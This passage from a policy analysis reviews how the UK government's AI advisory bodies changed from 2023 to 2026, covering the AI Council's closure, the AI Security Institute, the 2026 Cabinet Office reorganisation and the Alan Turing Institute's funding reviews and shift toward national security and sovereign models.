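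The UK government published its official notice, *AI Council* (2023), on 7 July. The notice gave the same explanation and cited the rule that members could serve for up to three years.

There was a limit on AI Council members' terms, but it explains very little about why the Council closed. The terms of reference presume that members will serve no more than two three-year terms, so ministers could have reappointed them. Anyone who joined in 2019 had already served for about four years. Even if every member had needed to leave, ministers could have appointed new ones. The expiry of the terms gave the government a convenient moment to close the Council, but it must have done so because it preferred a different way of taking advice.

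That preference is defensible, because DSIT covered much more than AI, the field was changing quickly, and a committee chosen in 2019 might not have the right expertise for every question in 2023. Hall herself called the pool of experts "a reasonable model". But she objected that officials consult a pool when they choose to, whereas members of a standing committee get to know the government's work over several years and can raise subjects that it hasn't asked about. She wanted a new council, perhaps with different people, to "hold the Government's feet to the fire".

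The pool was also slow to appear. Hall and her colleagues received letters inviting them to join, but by 17 October she had heard nothing since the summer and did not know whether she was still the skills champion. Nine days later, more than four months after the Council's last meeting, Scully (2023), a minister, answered a parliamentary question on why it had closed. He said in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* that DSIT "will be establishing" the wider group, and that it would make the advice more diverse.

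By then the CDEI's advisory board had closed too. Its eight members learned in August of the closure, which the board's web page dates to 9 September 2023. The government made no public announcement. The Record quoted DSIT as saying that the appointments were fixed-term and that it was now drawing on a broader group of experts. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who was the board's interim chair and also sat on the AI Council, said nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. Another former member told Computer Weekly there was "certainly an option for the board to continue".

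Later that month, some former members, including Lawrence, published a blog post about their time at the CDEI. One of them, Mimi Zou, praised its projects and expected it to keep leading the government's work on responsible AI despite the loss of its board.

In early September, just before the CDEI's board closed, the government appointed an advisory board for its new Frontier AI Taskforce, with figures from industry, universities and national security. So it had no general objection to formal boards, which is a further difficulty for the official account. The government seems to have moved its attention, and its advisers, to the risks of the most powerful systems, while the two older groups had mostly worked on other things.

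The Office for AI disappeared more gradually. In October 2023, Hall heard that it had grown a lot but was mainly organising the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It later became part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate, according to the UK government's *Office for Artificial Intelligence* page. Mostly its name and place in the organisation changed, since civil servants in the same department went on making AI policy.

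### Where the work went

The Frontier AI Taskforce began in 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, with a budget of £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, chaired it. Its director was Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, according to techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) reports that it had more than a hundred technical experts by October 2026.

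The AI Security Institute is much more capable than the Council was, but it does a different job. Hall had supported the Taskforce in the hope that it would look at building a British large language model, and she thought its turn towards safety was worthwhile but narrow. In April 2026 she told the Business and Trade Committee that the Institute was the best of its kind in the world (*Oral evidence*, 2026). She also said that with the Council gone, she could see no independent advice going into government. Lawrence, who gave evidence in the same session, thought that people with an interest in selling AI infrastructure dominated the advice that DSIT did get.

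Nine of the Council's 19 members, including the chair, were women. In UKTN's *AI policymaking captured by ‘tech bro takeover’, Professor Dame Wendy Hall warns* (2024), Hall complained that men from the technology industry had since taken over the conversation about AI policy. At the time, the AI Safety Institute's chair, director and all three research directors were men. A woman, Jade Leung, later became the Institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI.

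Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July 2026 and reorganised these arrangements in his first week. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, divided DSIT's work among other departments. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. It would also house a new AI Taskforce, within an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

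Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) named Lord Vallance as the Taskforce's chair. He had been the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic and, most recently, its science minister. In August, Ilott returned to run the Taskforce as its director general (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, 2026).

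The biggest difference from 2018 is the reporting line. The Office for AI reported to two secretaries of state, neither of whom dealt only with AI. The new Taskforce reports to the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, while Vallance reports directly to the Prime Minister. Narayan also attends Cabinet, which answers, after eight years, the Lords' question about who speaks for AI in Cabinet. Burnham has also taken up the subject himself, writing to the MPs who chair Commons select committees in his *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, dated 30 November 2026.

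The Taskforce has a stronger mandate than the Office had, since it directs the government's whole AI strategy and leads on adoption across the public sector. The July announcements gave it no new legal powers, so it will depend on the Prime Minister's backing to get other departments to act. The Government Digital Service offers some reason to think this can work. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, recalls that it had its early successes with online public services when it had the Cabinet Office's authority behind it.

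But Ball also thinks AI policy is now the most fragmented part of technology policy. The culture department is responsible for the government's AI incubator, and the business department for AI adoption in the wider economy and for emerging technologies. It isn't clear how much of this Narayan oversees from day to day. One consultant who works with government expected to get nothing done until September or October while officials changed jobs. The Lords' worry about overlapping institutions applies at least as well to this arrangement as to the one in 2018.

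The new design looks weaker on outside advice. In 2018 ministers planned a committee of independent experts and a separate ethics body with its own board, whereas the 2026 announcements rely on individuals. Vallance has great scientific experience, but he was a minister until that month and his job is to deliver the Prime Minister's programme, so he can hardly be its independent critic. Leung stepped back from her full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) said that she would continue as vice-chair of that institute and security adviser to the Taskforce, and that the Prime Minister would get a new AI adviser in due course.

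## The Alan Turing Institute as the national institute for AI

In 2017 the Alan Turing Institute worked on data science, the use of large bodies of data to answer scientific and practical questions. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, Warwick and University College London) had founded it in 2015 with EPSRC, its main public funder. In their tenth recommendation, Hall and Pesenti asked it to take on AI and to open up to universities other than its founders.

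Using an existing body was quicker than starting a new one, but it left an institute for the whole country with a constitution written for a partnership of five universities. Many of the later complaints arose from this mismatch.

### A national role on a similar budget

By the sector deal of April 2018, the Alan Turing Institute was already the national institute for both data science and AI. In his foreword to the Institute's *Turing 2.0 institute strategy* (2023), its chair, Doug Gurr, still put AI second, describing the aim as being "the national institute for data science (and later AI)".

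Eight more universities joined in 2018: Birmingham, Bristol, Exeter, Leeds, Manchester, Newcastle, Queen Mary University of London and Southampton. This met the request to expand beyond five universities, but the founders kept much of their power. EPSRC's independent *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) found that the founding agreement still set the rules in 2023, and called for an end to "the control exercised by the university founding members".

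The Institute's core funding did not grow much. This money paid for some research and for things project grants rarely cover, such as managers, rent, lawyers and IT. For the first five years, the government provided £42 million and the five founding universities £5 million each, an average of £13.4 million a year. EPSRC awarded £10 million for 2021–22. By 2023 its grant was £15 million a year, and the founders had stopped contributing to core costs. Core funding was then about 12% higher than at the start, while consumer prices had risen by about 30%. The Institute also earned money from grants and contracts, but that money had to be spent on specific purposes.

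### How the Institute works

The Institute is a charity and not-for-profit company headquartered in the British Library. EPSRC and the 13 universities are its members. In 2024 it had about 440 staff, who worked alongside seconded academics, visiting fellows and PhD students. It has had large collaborations with companies, including HSBC, Roche and Accenture, and advises the Ministry of Defence and local NHS trusts.

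This arrangement has advantages. Some industrial and foreign partners told EPSRC's panel that the Institute was a "one-stop shop", because one contact there could put them in touch with academics at several universities.

Critics often blame the Institute's structure. The core grant covers only part of the Institute's costs, so it has to find research money elsewhere and ends up competing with the universities it is meant to bring together. Academics outside the partnership had particular reason to resent this. The founding agreement also drew the trustees into operational decisions and let any board member veto a change that the rest wanted.

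### What its researchers have done

The Institute's best-known projects needed several kinds of expertise. In Project Bluebird, which began in 2021, its researchers worked on machine learning for air traffic control with the University of Exeter and NATS, Britain's main air traffic control company. EPSRC's panel credited them with the world's first AI system able to control a section of airspace in live trials.

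*Living with Machines* brought AI researchers and humanities scholars together to study the effects of mechanisation in the nineteenth century. During the pandemic, the Institute and the Royal Statistical Society set up a laboratory that recruited experts from across the country to answer the government's questions about COVID-19. At the Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security, officials and researchers from many disciplines work together on security policy.

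The Institute also produced work for people outside it to use. *The Turing Way* is a handbook on reproducible and ethical data science. The Institute hosts the UK AI Standards Hub and helped the Information Commissioner's Office write guidance on explaining AI decisions.

The panel thought this research was strong but was less sure that all of it needed a national institute. Some people in the field said a single university could have run the programmes, while others told the panel the opposite. The panel concluded that some programmes added something that ordinary research grants would not easily have produced, and that others did not. It gave no examples of the latter, so the criticism is difficult to check.

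### The 2024 five-year review

Nick Jennings, vice-chancellor of Loughborough University, chaired the panel, which worked from May to December 2023. Its six other external members included two people from the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, a professor from the London School of Economics and the transport department's chief scientific adviser. The panel was independent of the Institute but worked closely with its funder, EPSRC, which supplied the secretariat and an adviser, Kedar Pandya. Pandya was also the official responsible for the review.

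It found "clear value" in the Institute's first five years and recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding for another five. It also supported the new strategy, Turing 2.0, which concentrated research on defence and national security, the environment, and health. But it set four conditions:

- a new constitution, by the end of 2024
- a clearer account of what Turing 2.0 would achieve
- a business plan with targets and a list of activities to stop
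- a five-year financial plan

The last three were due by March 2024.

Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024) reported the panel's criticism of how the institute was governed. The panel's own word was "hindrance", but its criticism was still severe. It saw little justification for the founding universities' privileges, because they no longer paid towards core costs. It also advised UKRI, EPSRC's parent body, not to use the same model for another institute without understanding the consequences.

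The panel also struggled to work out how the Institute had spent its core grant, and received no financial projections for the next five years. EPSRC was partly responsible, because it had recently been awarding the grant one year at a time. The panel called this detrimental because the Institute couldn't start a long programme without taking a large risk.

Jean Innes, the chief executive, welcomed the review and replied that the Institute had already "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitutional documents. EPSRC said it had a plan for the remaining changes. By then the Chancellor had announced £100 million over five years, which Pandya described as long-term core funding in UKRI's *Review to shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. This averages £20 million a year, a third more than the panel's minimum.

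The government announced the funding in the March 2024 Budget. Three of the four plans were due that month, and the new constitution was due nine months later. EPSRC could still hold back payments, but a public promise of the full sum must have made the conditions less of a threat.

Times Higher Education noted that a report by Tony Blair and William Hague had already recommended winding down the Institute's functions because it had not kept Britain at the forefront of AI.

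### The dispute of 2025

The new strategy led to a long dispute inside the Institute. In early 2024, more than 180 staff signed a letter about diversity after the Institute appointed four men to senior scientific posts. That October, it began consulting on redundancies that could affect around 140 people, nearly a third of its staff. In December, 93 employees told the board that they had no confidence in the executive.

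Outside pressure on the Institute grew in July 2025, when the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, called for it to be "dismantled and rebuilt from the ground up", according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute must be rebuilt from ‘ground up’, says think tank* (2025). The think tank argued that the Institute needed new leadership and governance to play a credible part in the country's AI, data and security work. EPSRC's panel had criticised many of the same things but thought the Institute's leaders could fix them.

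In the same month Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, asked the board to concentrate on defence and national security and to change the leadership. Lord Vallance, then a minister, explained why in an answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). He said the Institute had made progress with its reforms but needed to move from a broad portfolio of projects to a narrower focus on national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. In August Kyle repeated his demands and warned that the government might review the Institute's long-term funding in 2026.

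Some staff then complained to the charity regulator, the Charity Commission, about governance and internal culture. They feared that the Institute might collapse if it lost its funding. Gurr and Innes responded with a commitment to honesty, integrity and transparency, which the complainants called performative. Gurr later said the claims had been independently investigated but did not name the investigator. The Commission closed the case in March 2026 without a statutory inquiry, but gave the trustees formal advice.

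Innes announced her departure on 4 September 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, Gurr and other leaders told staff afterwards that health and environmental research might continue with money from outside government. They then said that the Institute had to focus on the government's priorities, and allegedly that ministers had no interest in its work on digital society and policy. A spokesperson replied that the Institute was "shaping a new phase". Ministers kept insisting that the Institute was independent, which was true in law but hard to reconcile with a minister's threat to its main source of income.

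The trustees at first met only some of the ministers' demands. In October they announced a mission to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, but also one on environmental forecasting (Think Digital Partners, *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities*, 2025). They asked Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise on how the Institute could best support the government in defence and intelligence.

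### The two reviews of 2026

UKRI published a midterm review of the Institute at the start of April 2026, which UKTN covered on 2 April in *Alan Turing Institute deemed ‘unsatisfactory’ in review* (2026). UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* described the review as independent but did not name the panel. The reviewers found "clear evidence of scientific excellence", but judged that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". They wanted clearer priorities, a value-for-money framework agreed with EPSRC, and a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted the Institute to reinstate outside scientific advice, which suggests that some of the 2023 advisory arrangements had lapsed.

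In 2023 EPSRC's panel judged a strategy with three research areas appropriate for the next five years. Ministers asked for a narrower one in July 2025, and nine months later UKRI's reviewers found the Institute out of line with national priorities, partly because those priorities had changed. The finding on value for money is harder to excuse, since the 2024 conditions had already required a financial plan and regular monitoring. EPSRC shared responsibility here too, because it was supposed to do the monitoring.

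Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reports that the Institute had recently started a transformation programme when the review came out and was also changing its leaders. Gurr left that week to chair the Competition and Markets Authority. George Williamson was due to join as chief executive in May from the government unit that builds equipment for the intelligence agencies. UKRI promised to help him produce a plan and success criteria by September, which an independent assessor would then review.

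The latest review was more favourable. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on 'value for money'* (2026) reported on 30 November that it had found "positive progress" and judged the Institute to be on the right trajectory. It is not clear who conducted the review. The newspaper called it both an "academic review" and a "midterm review", and UKRI had also used the second term for the April exercise. The timing would fit the independent assessment of the September plan, but the link is unconfirmed. Progress towards value for money is also a weaker finding than satisfactory value for money, and a chief executive six months into the job can't have changed much yet.

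### Was the 2017 mandate at fault?

One explanation for this record is that Hall and Pesenti gave a single body too much to do. By 2023 people expected the Institute to carry out research, train specialists, advise ministers, represent Britain abroad and bring together everyone else in the field. EPSRC's panel found several conflicting ideas of what a national institute was and left the full definition to a wider discussion. The panel thought advising government on a large scale would by itself require a higher-level mandate, a different kind of staff and significant extra money.

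The other explanation is that the idea was sound but the Institute or its funders handled it badly. The vetoes, the annual grants and the unclear accounts had nothing to do with AI being in the remit, and the vetoes existed before the review. The successful projects also count in favour of the mandate, because air traffic controllers worked with machine-learning researchers, and statisticians from across the country worked together during the pandemic.

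Events after 2023 do little to help decide between the two diagnoses. Turing 2.0 narrowed the research, the trustees revised the constitution and the government provided five years of funding, so the Institute had at least a partial remedy for each diagnosis. UKRI's reviewers were still dissatisfied in 2026. But two years of redundancies and arguments over leadership made it hard to test either remedy properly, especially as ministers changed the objective halfway through.

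On balance, execution and funding explain more of the Institute's trouble than its breadth does, but its mandate was also incomplete. The review called for a "truly national" institute without saying what it should do for the universities outside it, and the official recommendation included no budget. Ministers accepted the title but did not address either omission for years. They found money when they cared enough about a purpose. The Foundation Model Taskforce began in 2023 with as much funding as the Institute received a year later to cover five years.

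### National resilience and British-controlled AI

In 2017, Hall and Pesenti used "national" mainly to describe who could take part in the Institute, which they wanted to help the AI industry grow. In the mission UKRI's reviewers later proposed, the word refers to the needs of the state.

The narrower mission has clear advantages. The Institute already had close links with the Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and a security department can say whether a tool is useful to it, while it is much harder to measure how well an institute has convened a research community. But the mission also conflicts in some ways with the original idea. Secret work is difficult to share with 13 universities, let alone the rest, and EPSRC's panel had warned of a possible tension between defence partnerships and responsible innovation. The Institute will also have to agree with the AI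 Security Institute on who does what, a question the panel raised when that body was new.

Williamson has argued for the change largely by pointing to Britain's dependence on other countries. In June 2026 the United States temporarily blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. *UK can't rely on AI that could be switched off* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told The Guardian Britain should not rely solely on systems that it can't inspect or control, or that somebody else could switch off. He said AI is already used in defence, critical infrastructure and healthcare. In his account, national resilience ranges from protecting such systems to detecting disinformation backed by foreign states.

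He wants the Institute to build smaller, nationally owned models that start-ups could use, rather than compete with the largest AI companies, whose budgets it can't match. This is closer to the 2017 review than the talk of defence makes it sound, because it would give young British companies something they could not afford to build.

The June episode makes the risk hard to dismiss. Whether small models are the answer depends on the task. A hospital would benefit from a modest system that it could keep running during a dispute with a foreign supplier. But a smaller British model would be a poor substitute for the most capable models in work that only they can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software. For that work, the country would still need access to the American systems or a far larger budget.

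The Institute has begun to recruit for this work. Its advertisement *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, posted on 23 October 2026, offers a permanent job at £96,000 to £115,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay their senior researchers. The summary of the post in its *Vacancy Search Results* also lists the Institute's "key strategic mission areas", which include the environment, sustainability and fundamental research in AI as well as defence and national security.
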